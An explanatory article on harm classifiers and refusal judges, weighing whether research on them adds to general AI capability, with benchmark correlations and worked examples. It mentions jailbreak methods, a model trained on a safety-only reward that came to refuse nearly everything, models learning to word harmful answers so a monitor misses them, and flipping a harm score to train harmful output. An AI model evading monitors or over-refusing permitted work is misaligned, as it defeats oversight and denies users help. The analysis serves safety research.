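# Harm and misuse classifiers: does research on them add to general AI capability?

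## What harm classifiers, refusal judges and capability spillover are

A harm classifier is a model that estimates how likely a request, an answer or a whole exchange is to be harmful. Companies that offer large language models, the text-generating systems behind chatbots such as Claude and ChatGPT, run harm classifiers alongside them to catch requests for help with things like chemical weapons and malware. A refusal judge decides whether an answer is a refusal, and often whether the refusal was right. Developers use the results of both to monitor and restrict models already in use and to train new ones.

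Some researchers regard work on harm classifiers and refusal judges as an unusually safe kind of AI research. Getting better at recognising a bomb recipe does not seem to give a model skills that its users can turn to any purpose, as better ways of rewarding correct mathematics during training do. Whether this is true depends on where developers apply the judgments and on what counts as a gain in capability.

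### From text to score to decision

Harm classifiers are often language models themselves. A developer fine-tunes an existing model by training it further on a narrower set of examples, in this case texts with labels such as "harmful" or "harmless". *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes a pair that Anthropic, the company behind Claude, made this way. Constitutional classifiers are harm classifiers that learn from synthetic examples, which a language model generates from written rules about allowed and forbidden content. Anthropic's plain-language account of the work, also titled *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), gives the example that recipes for mustard are allowed and recipes for mustard gas are not.

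One classifier of the pair checks the user's input. The other follows the answer as the model writes it, token by token (a token is a word or a piece of one). Suppose the answer consists of tokens t₁ to t_T, and y = 1 means that the complete answer is harmful. At every position k the output classifier estimates

p(y = 1 | t₁, …, t_k),

the probability that the whole answer will turn out harmful, given only the part so far. An answer that opens with the history of a nerve agent may stay history or may turn into instructions, so the estimate has to move as the text comes in. A threshold turns the estimate into a decision. At the first token where the estimate exceeds the threshold, the system stops the answer.

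The developer picks the threshold separately from training. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, which reports on the successor system, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) set the threshold so that a classifier would flag 0.1% of WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations. They chose an acceptable refusal rate first and then measured how well the classifier resisted attack at that setting.

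Where to draw the line between safe and unsafe content is partly a matter of policy. The Qwen Team's *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) presents a family of open harm classifiers that label content safe, unsafe or controversial. A strict mode counts controversial items as unsafe, and a loose mode counts them as safe. The team scored both modes by F1, a measure from 0 to 100 that is high only when a classifier catches most of the harmful items and most of the items it flags are harmful. On prompts from a dataset called Aegis, the largest model scored 91.4 in strict mode and 76.0 in loose mode. On OpenAI's moderation dataset, the same model scored 68.8 in strict mode and 81.3 in loose mode. The order flipped because the people who labelled Aegis were stricter than those who labelled OpenAI's dataset.

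Dual-use requests, which could serve a beneficial or a harmful purpose, make classification harder. A toxicology student and a poisoner can ask the same question in the same words. A developer who is more worried about missing the poisoner than about blocking the student may set the classifier to block a band of probably harmless requests, called the safety margin. Some systems use a fallback instead of a refusal, sending the flagged request to a less capable model.

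### Telling a refusal from an answer

Recognising refusals also takes a trained model, even though chatbots tend to refuse in stock phrases. *A Blind Spot in Alignment* (2026), a study of biosecurity risks, compared several methods of detecting refusals with human labels on 200 answers from 32 models. A search for 31 set phrases such as "I'm sorry" and "I cannot" missed 41 of the 94 refusals, mostly because the models had declined indirectly. A fine-tuned refusal judge agreed with the human consensus 90% of the time. The two human annotators agreed with each other 90.5% of the time, so a better judge could have gained little on that sample.

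Much of the remaining disagreement is over responses that only partly answer a request. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) tested WildGuard, an open classifier that many researchers use as a refusal judge, on responses to XSTest, a set of 450 prompts that mixes unsafe requests with harmless ones that look similar. WildGuard matched the majority of three annotators on 89.5% of responses, and the paper attributes the mismatches to ambiguous partial compliance rather than systematic error. *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces* (2026) addresses part of the problem by adding a third category to direct answers and direct refusals. Its judge also labels indirect refusals, which offer alternatives without answering the question.

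Deciding whether a refusal was *right* also requires deciding whether the request was harmful. A refusal judge that does this is in effect also a harm classifier, and is subject to all the same disputes about what counts as harmful.

### Gate, reward and grader

A developer can put a judgment of harm to work in three places.

When used as a gate, the classifier sits outside the model and blocks anything that scores above the threshold. It doesn't change the model's weights, which are the numbers that training adjusts and that hold what the model has learned, so removing the gate leaves the same model.

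A classifier's judgment can be used as a reward to train a model. In reinforcement learning, a model produces answers, each answer gets a score, and training shifts the model's weights towards the kinds of answers that scored well. A reward model is a model that provides this score. If the score comes from checking an answer against a list of written criteria, it is called a rubric reward. The Qwen Team tried the simplest version on a small model: a reward of 1 if Qwen3Guard judged both the model's reasoning and its final answer safe, and 0 otherwise. A model can earn the full reward by refusing everything, and when this model answered without reasoning first, its refusal rate on the test prompts rose from 12.9% to 96.6%. The team's other reward added a score for helpfulness and a penalty for refusals, which is where training uses a refusal judge.

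In grading, the judgment is used only for measurement. A jailbreak is a way of prompting a system so that it gives answers its safeguards should block. To tell when one had worked, Sharma and colleagues had a language model write a rubric of the details that a truly harmful answer would contain, and another step counted how many of them appeared. Graders also have faults. When Anthropic opened its system to public attack in February 2025, the automated grader refused to grade about 1% of submissions, and about 10% for one of the questions.

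Using the same judge to train and grade a model can inflate the grade, because the model may learn what the judge misses. The Qwen Team therefore used a larger Qwen model and WildGuard, rather than Qwen3Guard, to grade the safety of models trained with Qwen3Guard.

### False alarms when harm is rare

A classifier's false positives are the harmless items it flags as harmful, and its false negatives are the harmful items it misses. Over-refusal is a broader term for when a system refuses, blocks or downgrades a harmless request, whether because of a classifier's false positive or because training has made the model too cautious.

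When harmful requests are rare, most of the requests a classifier flags can be harmless, even if it catches nearly all the harmful ones. In a hypothetical example, 100 of a million requests are harmful. A classifier that catches 95 of them and flags 0.05% of the harmless ones (its false-positive rate) would flag about 500 harmless requests.

| | Harmful | Harmless | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
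| Flagged | 95 | about 500 | about 595 |
| Let through | 5 | about 999,400 | about 999,405 |
| Total | 100 | 999,900 | 1,000,000 |

Of the 595 flags, only 95 are right, or 16%. If every request comes from a different person, roughly five out of six blocked users are innocent, even though the classifier errs on only one harmless request in two thousand. In general, with π for the share of requests that are harmful, r for the share of harmful requests caught and f for the false-positive rate,

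share of flags that are right = πr / (πr + (1 − π)f).

When π is tiny, the result depends mostly on f. Overlooking this is called the base-rate fallacy. *PreAct-Bench* (2026), a test of systems that try to predict misconduct by language models, gives its own example in which only 44% of flagged queries are malicious.

Ordinary benchmarks hide this effect because they tend to contain about as many harmful items as harmless ones. On an evenly split test set, more than 99.9% of the example classifier's flags would be correct. *SITO* (2026), an evaluation of a commercial text-safety service, makes this point and therefore also reports results at assumed harm rates of 1%, 5% and 10%, compared with 0.01% in the example above.

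The false-positive rate for a deployed chatbot is hard to determine. Cunningham and colleagues report that their final system flagged 0.05% of production queries, but that figure includes justified flags as well as mistaken ones.

In the example, catching all 100 harmful requests instead of 95 would stop five more, which may matter enormously if one is a serious attempt at a weapon, but users with harmless requests would notice no difference. Halving the false-positive rate would spare 250 of those users from being wrongly flagged. A developer can do that by raising the threshold, which lets more harmful requests through, or by building a classifier that separates the two groups better. A better classifier is a research result that also improves the product.

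### What would count as spillover

General capability means performance across many unrelated tasks, such as reasoning, coding and knowledge. Capability spillover is the general capability that a piece of safety research adds, intended or not. The idea goes back at least to *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (Hendrycks and Mazeika, 2022), which calls it "capabilities externalities". The paper compares two improvements to an existing model, one that raises only its score on a safety measure and one that also raises its general capability. It argues that only the first is a clear gain for safety, because a more intelligent model can do more harm as well as avoid more mistakes. It recommends that safety researchers measure and report both safety and general capability.

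That leaves open what to measure. Hendrycks and Mazeika's checklist includes whether a project advances general "classification" or "helpfulness", among many other goals. Read literally, "classification" covers every harm classifier, which seems too broad to be useful. It is more useful to ask how the research could add to general capability, and there are four possible routes.

The most direct route for capability spillover is through the trained model's weights. Training on a harm reward changes the weights, which could make the model better or worse at other tasks. A gain is more likely when the reward also measures what users like, because users prefer smarter models, as Hendrycks and Mazeika observe. A gate doesn't change the weights of the model it guards. Spillover through the weights is the easiest kind to test for, by running general benchmarks before and after training, but many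 researchers check only whether the model got worse. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner tested every safety-trained model on academic knowledge, school mathematics and instruction-following. They rejected any method that made the model clearly worse, but would not have rejected one for making it better.

Spillover can also happen through reusable methods. A technique for recognising harm, such as a more efficient way to make training examples or a more reliable grader, may work just as well for rewarding good code. Benchmarks on the original safety model would not detect this gain, because it appears later in someone else's model. Hendrycks and Mazeika give an example from their own work. To test whether game-playing agents behave morally, their group modified a popular software library to generate text more efficiently, and they concede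 that this contributed to capabilities research. They rate the effect as low because other tools already gave similar speed-ups. In general, a method that would have appeared a month later anyway brings capability gains forward by only a month.

A third possibility is a more useful product. When a company cuts false alarms, customers get more answers, though the underlying model's knowledge is unchanged. This is a capability gain if it is measured on the whole system, where a blocked question counts as a failure, but not if it is measured on the bare model. The field does not use the term consistently. In its summary of the experiment by Chen and colleagues, Anthropic gives more frequent refusals as an example of how safety training might degrade a model's capabilities. By that standard, removing needless refusals would count as an improvement in capabilities. The definition of general capability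 used here excludes it, because unblocking chemistry questions does not add to a model's knowledge of chemistry. The commercial value is real under either definition.

Finally, better safeguards may lead companies to release stronger models sooner, though this does not make any individual model more capable. Anthropic says it wants better defences against jailbreaks so that it can safely deploy increasingly capable models, and its policy permits deployment once safeguards have reduced the risks to acceptable levels. Hendrycks and Mazeika also mention the worry that safety work could create a false sense of security and lead companies to deploy too early.

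### Why the question matters now

AI systems have begun to do parts of AI research, so someone has to decide which parts to automate first. Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, warn that automation may speed up capabilities work more than safety work, because safety is harder to measure, and they urge companies to track the difference. Outsiders will struggle to track it. When the evaluation group METR studied how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic, the company redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic said it did this because the information could accelerate other developers, which is a concern about spillover through methods.

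Reward research on harm and refusal looks like a good first assignment for AI agents because much of it is easy to score. Chen and colleagues had teams of Claude agents devise training methods against ten kinds of misbehaviour, including compliance with jailbreaks. They call such work comparatively safe to automate because fixes are tested on a benchmark rather than judged by a fallible human. Each agent cost about $4 an hour to run, compared with the $150 an hour they paid human researchers. At that price a laboratory can buy a great deal of this research, and capability spillover too small to worry about in a single paper could add up.

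## The argument that harm classifiers add little capability

The case for harm classifiers as a safe research topic has four steps.

1. A harm classifier has a narrow target: it only has to separate dangerous requests and answers from the rest.
2. It sits outside the model it guards, so it leaves that model's weights unchanged.
3. Learning to recognise harm does not teach the skills, such as reasoning and coding, that make a model stronger in general.
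4. Research on harm classifiers therefore improves safety more than it improves capability.

The conclusion compares two quantities, so it matters only to someone who thinks that safety research should be judged by that comparison.

### Where the comparison comes from

Nielsen (2024) traces the term "differential technological development" to a 2002 paper by the philosopher Nick Bostrom. It means holding back dangerous technologies while speeding up those that make the world safer. Bostrom was concerned with the order in which whole technologies arrive. In a passage quoted in *Differential technological development*, a page on the Effective Altruism Forum, he argues that getting nanotechnology before superintelligence would do little to reduce the risks of superintelligence. He also recommends vigorous work on information technology and surveillance, because both could reduce many kinds of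 risk. A harm classifier that reads every request to a chatbot is partly information technology and partly surveillance. *Risk-sensitive innovation* (Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues, 2024) proposes a similar approach to synthetic biology and AI, using low-emission energy as its model of a well-timed technology.

Hendrycks and Mazeika, who cite Bostrom's paper, applied the idea to single pieces of research. Their illustration plots image-recognition models by their accuracy on a standard test and by their skill at anomaly detection, which means spotting inputs unlike those a model was trained on. More accurate models tend to be better at anomaly detection too, so a researcher can raise the safety score just by building a better model. A method makes a distinct contribution to safety only if it beats that trend. Suppose the safety score usually rises by b points for each point of capability,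 and a method changes safety by ΔS and capability by ΔC. The gain beyond the trend is then

D = ΔS − bΔC.

With b = 0.5, a method that adds 6 points of safety and 10 points of capability has a D of 1, while one that adds 4 points of safety and no capability has a D of 4. A classifier outside the model doesn't change the guarded model's capability, so ΔC is zero and the whole safety gain counts.

This formula assigns no penalty to the added capability itself. Hendrycks and Mazeika think capability has mixed effects on safety, but they advise cautious researchers to keep ΔC close to zero. They respond to the objection that some safety problems can't be studied without more capable models by arguing that plenty of neglected problems can, and that the rest of the field will advance capabilities anyway.

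A drawback of the stricter rule is that it allows a trivial project with no spillover but rejects one that would prevent many attacks and speed up capabilities slightly. Choosing between the two requires deciding how much added capability a given safety gain justifies, which Hendrycks and Mazeika do not specify.

Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) apply the standard to misuse in *Safetywashing*, their term for passing off capability gains as safety progress. They examined tests that measure how much a model knows that would help with biological, chemical and cyber attacks. Researchers use these tests to judge methods for suppressing such knowledge. Ren and colleagues concluded that the tests are hard to abuse for safetywashing, because stronger models tend to know more dangerous things and so score worse. This is encouraging for misuse research in general, but it is weaker evidence about harm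 classifiers, which have to recognise dangerous knowledge rather than lack it.

A post that Hendrycks co-wrote for the series *Pragmatic AI Safety* rates individual safety topics for spillover into general capabilities. It describes spillover as especially easy to avoid in anomaly detection, and lists catching malicious users among the uses of anomaly detection.

### A narrow target that takes broad knowledge

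A classifier needs some knowledge of chemistry to tell a harmless laboratory question from a step towards making a nerve agent, and some understanding of fiction to recognise a weapons request presented as a film script. Developers supply this knowledge by building the classifier from an existing language model.

Better language models very likely make better harm classifiers, but that doesn't mean better harm classifiers make better language models, so it does not by itself refute the argument that they add little capability. For every topic in the post, Hendrycks asks separately how much general progress would help with the problem and how much progress on the problem would help general capabilities.

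The dependence does affect how much credit the research deserves. If harm classifiers improve with each new generation of models, part of the improvement would have happened without the research. Ren and colleagues advise safety researchers to avoid problems that larger models are likely to solve. It is unclear whether harm classification is one of these problems, since attackers will have the larger models too.

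The target also stops being narrow when researchers add to it. Hendrycks and Mazeika describe how this happens with truthfulness, which combines honesty, well-judged confidence and accuracy. Improving accuracy is capability research, so they recommend working on honesty and confidence instead. Judgments of refusals can be divided in the same way. Judging whether a request is dangerous is a narrow task, but judging whether an answer was as helpful as it could safely be means assessing its overall quality. The Qwen Team's combined reward for safety and helpfulness came close to measuring that. The premise holds for a pure harm score and gets weaker with every added term that rewards good answers.

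### Leaving the weights alone

Using a classifier as a gate leaves the main model's weights unchanged, almost by definition. Hendrycks writes in his post that most anomaly detection research takes a fixed model and tries to extract better warning scores from it, which largely avoids spillover into general capability.

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) sets out Google DeepMind's plan for preventing severe harm from advanced AI and makes the same distinction. Classifiers that output a probability of harm are among the defences around the model, and so is restricting a dangerous model to vetted users. Other defences change the model itself, by training it to refuse harmful requests or trying to remove dangerous knowledge from it.

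The argument assumes that the classifier leaves the model's weights unchanged. This is no longer true once a developer uses the classifier's score as a reward in training, so the argument can't rule out a gain in capability. Capability could also fall. Shah and colleagues warn that removing dangerous knowledge may damage beneficial uses too much to be practical.

Researchers could try to keep the guarantee by agreeing to use harm classifiers only as gates. There is also a safety reason to do so. Shah and colleagues, discussing AI systems that pursue goals their developers did not intend, caution that training a system against a monitor may teach it to hide bad behaviour rather than stop it. A chatbot trained against a harm classifier could similarly learn to word harmful answers so that the classifier misses them.

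Such an agreement probably wouldn't last, however, because someone who publishes a good harm classifier can't control whether others use it for training. Google DeepMind's own plan includes training models to refuse, and a harm classifier is an obvious source of rewards for that. Ren and colleagues also report that similar conventions have a poor record. Early research on robustness to corrupted inputs used measures that controlled for a model's general ability, but later work gradually moved to measures that did not.

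### Is recognising harm a general skill?

The claim that learning to recognise harm teaches a model nothing general is the most disputed of the four. The closest existing debate is about adversarial robustness, which is a model's ability to withstand inputs designed to cause mistakes, including jailbreaks. Ren and colleagues collect arguments from both sides of that debate and call all of them dubious.

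Those who see robustness as separate from capability argue that robustness concerns rare cases, while general ability shows up in average performance. Hardening a program against malformed inputs does not generally make it faster or easier to use. Optical illusions fool even intelligent people, which suggests that intelligence alone does not remove such weaknesses, and attackers improve along with defenders.

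Their opponents reply that robustness *is* capability. Self-driving cars have spread slowly because they are not robust enough, so making them more robust would make them more capable. More fundamentally, a model that withstands attacks must understand its inputs better and handle new and harder cases, which is much of what people mean by intelligence. Some add that a superintelligent system would not fall for simple tricks, so models will become more robust as they become more intelligent.

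The car example is weak support for spillover into general capability, because a more reliable car is a better product but no better at unrelated tasks. The point about internal grasp is more serious, since a classifier that can recognise a weapons request written in cipher or an obscure dialect has arguably learned something about ciphers and dialects. But if the classifier is used only as a filter, it outputs only a score, and what it has learned does not help the chatbot write better code. The objection is more convincing when developers train the chatbot itself on the same examples or on the classifier's score.

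Whether training a harm classifier on attacks adds to general capability may depend on the kind of attack. According to Hendrycks's post, nearly all methods for making image models robust failed to improve their ordinary accuracy, and training on attacks reduced it considerably. For text, computer-generated attacks did little for general capabilities, but difficult examples written by people seemed to improve them. The post gives this only one sentence, and the models it described were far weaker than today's. Still, it is some evidence against the argument, because jailbreaks written by people are natural training material for a classifier that has to recognise them.

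Ren and colleagues conclude more generally that verbal arguments are a poor guide to what measurements will show. They found that several older robustness tests mostly tracked general capability while jailbreak tests did not, though people had given much the same reasons for thinking both were distinct from it. They particularly distrust abstract arguments that take several deductive steps to reach a conclusion about how deep learning will behave. The argument that harm classifiers add little capability is of this kind. If its first three premises each had an independent 80% chance of being true, the chance that all three were true would be 0.8³, or about 51%, though the conclusion might still be right for some other reason. Ren and colleagues also complain that research often passes as safety work because a safety team or a well-known safety researcher did it. Research on harm classifiers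 could easily pass as safety work for the same reason.

Ren and colleagues do not always follow their own advice. For dangerous knowledge, they skip the verbal arguments because they consider it obvious that stronger models will do worse on the tests, and their measurements confirm this. Reasoning seems to work well when a claim follows almost directly from the definitions, as the claim about a gate and the model's weights does, but it is much worse at predicting what a network will learn in training.

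### If misuse is not the main danger

Low spillover matters little if the research doesn't reduce an important risk. One argument in Ren and colleagues' collection is that malicious use is a distraction. They quote a stark version of it, in which nobody knows how to control artificial general intelligence (AGI), so everyone dies no matter who builds it first, and bad actors cannot cause a worse outcome than well-meaning ones.

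Hendrycks and Mazeika in effect reply that rogue actors could still use AI to do great harm, even if researchers learn to make AI systems pursue the intended goals and the superpowers agree not to build destructive ones. A single malevolent actor might be enough. Stealing and spreading a powerful AI system could also be as simple as copying a file, which was never true of nuclear weapons.

The objection rests on the premise that nobody can control powerful AI, and the reply on the premise that somebody can, so neither refutes the other. How much misuse matters depends partly on which premise is more likely to be true, and also on how long the world has AI that can help someone build a weapon but cannot yet escape human control. Preventing misuse is clearly worthwhile during that period, whatever comes after it.

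Shah and colleagues divide the risks into misuse, misalignment (when an AI system knowingly acts against its developer's intent), honest mistakes by AI systems, and harms that arise from the interaction of many parties. Their plan concentrates on misuse and misalignment, and it uses monitoring against both. Hendrycks's post mentions that detectors of malicious use might catch AI systems as well as people. If so, some research on harm classifiers would be useful even if human misuse turned out to be a minor problem.

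The objection is about the value of the safety gain and gives no reason to think the capability gain is larger than claimed. If it is correct, research on harm classifiers wastes effort that could have gone to the control problem, without speeding up AI.

### Turning a harm score upside down

The comparison between safety and general capability leaves out one danger. If someone reverses the sign of a score that can train a model to avoid harm, the score can train it to cause harm instead.

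Ziegler and colleagues did this by accident, as they reported in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019). They were training a language model to continue passages of text in ways that human raters would like. In simplified form, training maximised

r − βK,

where r is the reward model's score, K measures how far the model has drifted from its original, natural-sounding language, and β sets how heavily drift is penalised. A change to the code flipped the sign of the reward. That would usually have produced gibberish, but the same bug also flipped the sign of the penalty, and the combined effect was to maximise −r − βK. The model therefore learned to write fluent text that raters would hate. The raters had instructions to give very low scores to sexually explicit text, so the model soon wrote nothing else, however innocent the opening. The researchers were asleep at the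 time and discovered the problem only after training had finished.

Someone with access to a model's weights and a harm classifier could do the same on purpose. General benchmarks might not show any change, so a researcher who followed Hendrycks and Mazeika's advice to measure general capability could miss the problem. The problem counts as a reduction in ΔS, the safety side of the comparison.

Most harm classifiers probably add little capability. Explicit text is already easy to write, and rewarding a model for dangerous instructions has little effect if it never produces any that work. A classifier with a wide safety margin also gives high scores to a lot of text that is merely alarming, so a model trained to maximise its score might learn to sound dangerous without being much use to a criminal. This protection weakens as classifiers get more precise, because a score that reliably distinguishes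 working instructions from alarming nonsense is more useful both for blocking those instructions and for training a model to produce them.

### What reasoning cannot decide

Logic alone shows that a gate does not make the model behind it more capable, but it cannot show whether training on judgments of harm makes a model better or worse at mathematics, or by how much. It also cannot show whether a technique invented for harm classifiers will help other researchers reward good code, since that depends on what they need and already have. A developer can settle the question about training by giving the harm reward to only one of two copies of a model, training them otherwise in the same way, and giving both the same tests of mathematics and coding.

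## How safety scores and capability scores move together across models

Comparing existing models is cheaper than training two copies of a model. If the models that best resist misuse are also the best at mathematics and general knowledge, a higher safety score may only reflect greater general capability. Ren and colleagues tested for this pattern in 2024 across a wide range of safety benchmarks. Their jailbreak results seem to support the view that misuse research has little to do with general capability, but comparing models gives only indirect evidence about the effects of research.

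### From a table of scores to a correlation

The method starts with a table that has a row for each model and a column for each capability benchmark. Ren and colleagues rescaled every column to a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, so that an easy test and a hard one count equally. They then applied principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sum of the columns on which the models differ most. If z_ij is model i's rescaled score on benchmark j, and w_j is the weight of that benchmark, the model's capability score is

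s_i = w₁z_i1 + w₂z_i2 + … + w_b z_ib.

The analysis picks the weights that make the variance of s as large as possible, given that their squares must add up to 1.

The last step ranks the models twice, by capability score and by a safety benchmark on which higher means safer, and calculates the Spearman correlation between the two rankings. It is +1 if the orders are identical, −1 if one is the reverse of the other, and near 0 if they are unrelated. For n models without ties, with d_i as the difference between model i's two ranks,

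ρ = 1 − 6Σd_i² / (n(n² − 1)).

Here is an example with five invented models and only two capability benchmarks.

| Model | Mathematics | Knowledge | Capability score | Jailbreaks resisted (%) | Weapons questions wrong (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 20 | 55 | −1.41 | 80 | 70 |
| B | 50 | 45 | −1.06 | 60 | 65 |
| C | 40 | 60 | −0.35 | 90 | 55 |
| D | 60 | 65 | 0.71 | 50 | 50 |
| E | 80 | 75 | 2.12 | 70 | 35 |

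The mathematics scores have a mean of 50 and a standard deviation of 20, and the knowledge scores have a mean of 60 and a standard deviation of 10. Model A is therefore 1.5 standard deviations below average in mathematics and 0.5 below in knowledge. Two positively correlated benchmarks always get equal weights of 1/√2, so A's capability score is (−1.5 − 0.5)/√2 = −1.41. In this example, the capability score captures 82.5% of the variation in the two columns.

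From weakest to strongest, the models have capability ranks 1 to 5 and jailbreak ranks 4, 2, 5, 1 and 3. The squared differences add up to 26, so ρ = 1 − 156/120 = −0.3. For the weapons questions, the order is exactly reversed, so ρ is −1. Five models are far too few for a real study. Removing model A alone would change the jailbreak correlation from −0.3 to 0.

### The 2024 figures

Ren and colleagues used 12 capability benchmarks, ranging from school mathematics to medical exams, and 26 open chat models. The strongest of these models, such as Llama 3 70B, are now far behind the frontier. The capability score captured 70.8% of the variation in the benchmark results. The researchers report correlations as percentages, where 100% is a perfect correlation, and call anything below 40% low. The average correlation between any two capability benchmarks was 67.5%.

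| Benchmark | What a high score means | Correlation with capability |
| --- | --- | --- |
| MT-Bench | Good answers in conversation, as judged by a language model | 78.7% |
| GPQA | Right answers to graduate-level science questions | 77.7% |
| Human jailbreaks | Resists jailbreak prompts written by people | −31.4% |
| TAP | Resists prompts that another language model writes and refines | −42.8% |
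| GCG | Resists computer-optimised strings added to a request | −28.4% |
| WMDP, biology | Wrong answers to questions about hazardous biology | −87.5% |
| WMDP, chemistry | The same for chemistry | −81.1% |
| WMDP, cybersecurity | The same for cyberattacks | −86.0% |

The table includes MT-Bench and GPQA because safety researchers had used MT-Bench to measure alignment with human preferences and GPQA for experiments on supervising AI systems that know more than their supervisors. Scores on both turned out to rise with models' general capability, as scores on ordinary capability tests do.

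The figures for WMDP, a multiple-choice test of weapons-related knowledge, are negative because the scoring counts a wrong answer as safe. With the usual scoring, the biology result would be +87.5%. The scores of more recent models are harder to interpret because some of these models refuse to answer. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and counted refusals as wrong answers wherever a question had a correct one. Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused 666 of 1,000 WMDP questions, so its score reflects its refusals as much as its knowledge.

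The three jailbreak figures are more relevant, but their similarity makes them look like stronger evidence than they are. With 26 models, two unrelated rankings would give a correlation beyond ±39% about one time in twenty, and only the TAP result is outside that range. *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* (2026) also reanalysed the data and found that the three jailbreak scores clearly correlate with each other, so it merged them into one. It is unclear whether stronger models of that generation resisted jailbreaks less well, but the data make it very unlikely that jailbreak resistance rose strongly with capability, as MT-Bench scores did.

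### Why comparing models does not measure spillover

Training on judgments of harm can improve capability considerably without changing the correlation between safety and capability scores. If every developer started this training and it added five points to every model's mathematics score, the models' ranking would not change, so the correlation would stay the same. A positive correlation can also appear when safety work does not improve capability. A company with excellent engineers may do well on both safety and mathematics even if its safety work contributed nothing to the mathematics.

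The study is also limited to the resistance that training built into the weights, because the 26 models had no external classifiers. Adding classifiers could change the correlation without changing any model. In the invented example, suppose the developers of D and E, the two strongest models, add a classifier that raises their jailbreak resistance to 95% and 97%. The correlation rises from −0.3 to +0.9, though neither model has become more capable. A company that guards its strongest models most heavily would produce this pattern.

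How benchmarks are scored may also matter. Desai and colleagues found that sharing a language-model judge was a better predictor of how closely two benchmarks correlated than sharing a subject. Most capability tests check answers against a key, while jailbreak tests usually need a model to judge the response, so scoring could explain part of the gap between them. It probably doesn't explain all of the gap, since MT-Bench also uses a language-model judge and still tracked capability closely.

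### Newer models

The closest later check is *Safety, or Just Capability?* by Wang, Han and colleagues (2026). They gave models 50 forbidden requests in each of three published jailbreak templates and measured capability with GPQA and MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge. The correlation between capability and jailbreak resistance was +0.08 across 21 models released in 2024 and 2025, and +0.34 (95% interval +0.03 to +0.60) when they enlarged the group to 41 models.

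The slightly negative link of 2024 may therefore have become mildly positive, but the difference between the two groups is small enough to be chance. If the change is real, one possible reason is that the developers of the strongest models now put more effort into safeguards. Wang and colleagues tested their original group of models through the providers' online interfaces, so any filter a provider used would have counted towards the model's score.

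A model's resistance to jailbreaks seems to depend more on who developed it than on how capable it is. Among seven developers with at least three models each, the developer accounted for roughly 57% of the variation in resistance that remained after adjusting for capability. This suggests that resistance may depend on deliberate safety work, but other differences between developers could also explain it.

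*PropensityBench* (2025), which tests models acting as agents, found a similarly weak link for a different kind of safety. Its safety score had a correlation of about 0.10 with LMArena, a ranking based on users' votes. The later results are all far below the 78.7% of MT-Bench, so they support the general conclusion from 2024 that capability alone predicts resistance to misuse poorly.

### Recognising harm tracks capability more closely

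R-Judge, one of the benchmarks that Wang and colleagues tested, is closer to a harm classifier's task than resisting jailbreaks is. A model must judge whether each of 571 records of AI agents at work is safe or unsafe.

Stronger models did better on this task. Across 20 models, balanced accuracy (the average of the shares of unsafe and harmless records judged correctly) correlated at +0.71 with MMLU and +0.49 with GPQA. Ren and colleagues had found a similar split in machine ethics. Scores on ETHICS, which tests whether a model recognises everyday moral considerations, correlated with capability at 82.2%, while good behaviour in a set of text adventure games correlated at −49.9%.

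This supports the suspicion that harm classifiers improve along with the language models they are built from, but it gives no evidence that improving the classifiers improves the models.

By contrast, specificity, the share of harmless records a model recognises as harmless, correlated only weakly with capability scores (+0.16 with MMLU and +0.07 with GPQA). Llama 3.1 8B recognised just 4% of the harmless records and the much larger Llama 3.1 70B only 11%, while Amazon's Nova Lite recognised 94% despite a slightly lower GPQA score than the 70B model. How often a model raises a false alarm may depend less on how much it understands than on how much evidence of harm it needs before calling a record unsafe. A model can get perfect specificity by calling everything safe, so the measure means little without the share of unsafe records caught.

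The benchmark's official measure, F1, has the opposite weakness. If a share π of the records is unsafe, a model that answers "unsafe" every time gets an F1 of 2π/(1 + π). On R-Judge, π is 0.527, so such a model would score 0.690 out of 1, higher than five of the 21 models that gave valid answers.

### Over-refusal

Desai and colleagues included three tests of over-refusal, which use harmless prompts from XSTest, a variant called SGXSTest, and OR-Bench. A higher score on each means fewer needless refusals. Models that did well on tests of refusing harmful requests tended to do badly on these, with an average correlation of −0.42. The obvious explanation is that models differ in overall caution. A more cautious model refuses more of everything, which raises its score on harmful requests and lowers its score on harmless ones, even if it is no better at telling them apart.

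The correlation was −0.51 among models released before October 2024 and −0.30 among later ones. Newer models may be better at separating harmful requests from harmless ones, but the researchers did not test whether the difference between the two correlations could be due to chance.

Over-refusal also seems to be distinct from general capability. OR-Bench correlated much more strongly with the other over-refusal tests than with tests of reasoning, knowledge or comprehension. The difference in average strength was 0.52 to 0.62, depending on the type of capability. A moderate relationship with capability is still possible, because correlations can be as high as 1, so a gap of 0.52 leaves room for an average correlation of up to 0.48. When Desai and colleagues split the models into older and newer halves, the smallest gap fell below 0.4 in each half and was no longer clearly different from zero.

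Correlations across a small number of models can be misleading. With seven models, Wang and colleagues seemed to find a trade-off like the one between refusal and over-refusal, in which models that completed fewer harmful tasks as agents were worse at recognising harmless records. The correlation was −0.64, but it changed to +0.02 with 18 models. When they drew random groups of seven from the 18, a quarter of the groups had a correlation of 0.5 or stronger, either positive or negative.

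*Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026) sent 7,664 prompts from ten public test sets to six recent models and found that the classic over-refusal sets are close to saturated, meaning that nearly all the models score near the maximum. When a test is saturated, the remaining differences between models are mostly noise, so a correlation with capability means very little. The study also logged blocks by the providers' own classifiers separately from refusals by the models. Most over-refusal figures don't separate the two, though an overly strict classifier and an overly cautious model need different remedies.

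Some models still often refuse harmless audio requests, even though scores on text prompts have saturated. *AOR-Bench* (2026) tests models that take audio as input, and on its harmless requests Qwen3-Omni refused 48.8% of the time and MiMo-V2-Omni 45.4%. Refusals fell when the researchers added a written description of a request's background. Some over-refusal therefore comes from failing to use context, which is closer to a gap in comprehension than to excessive caution. Reducing it could require a more capable model.

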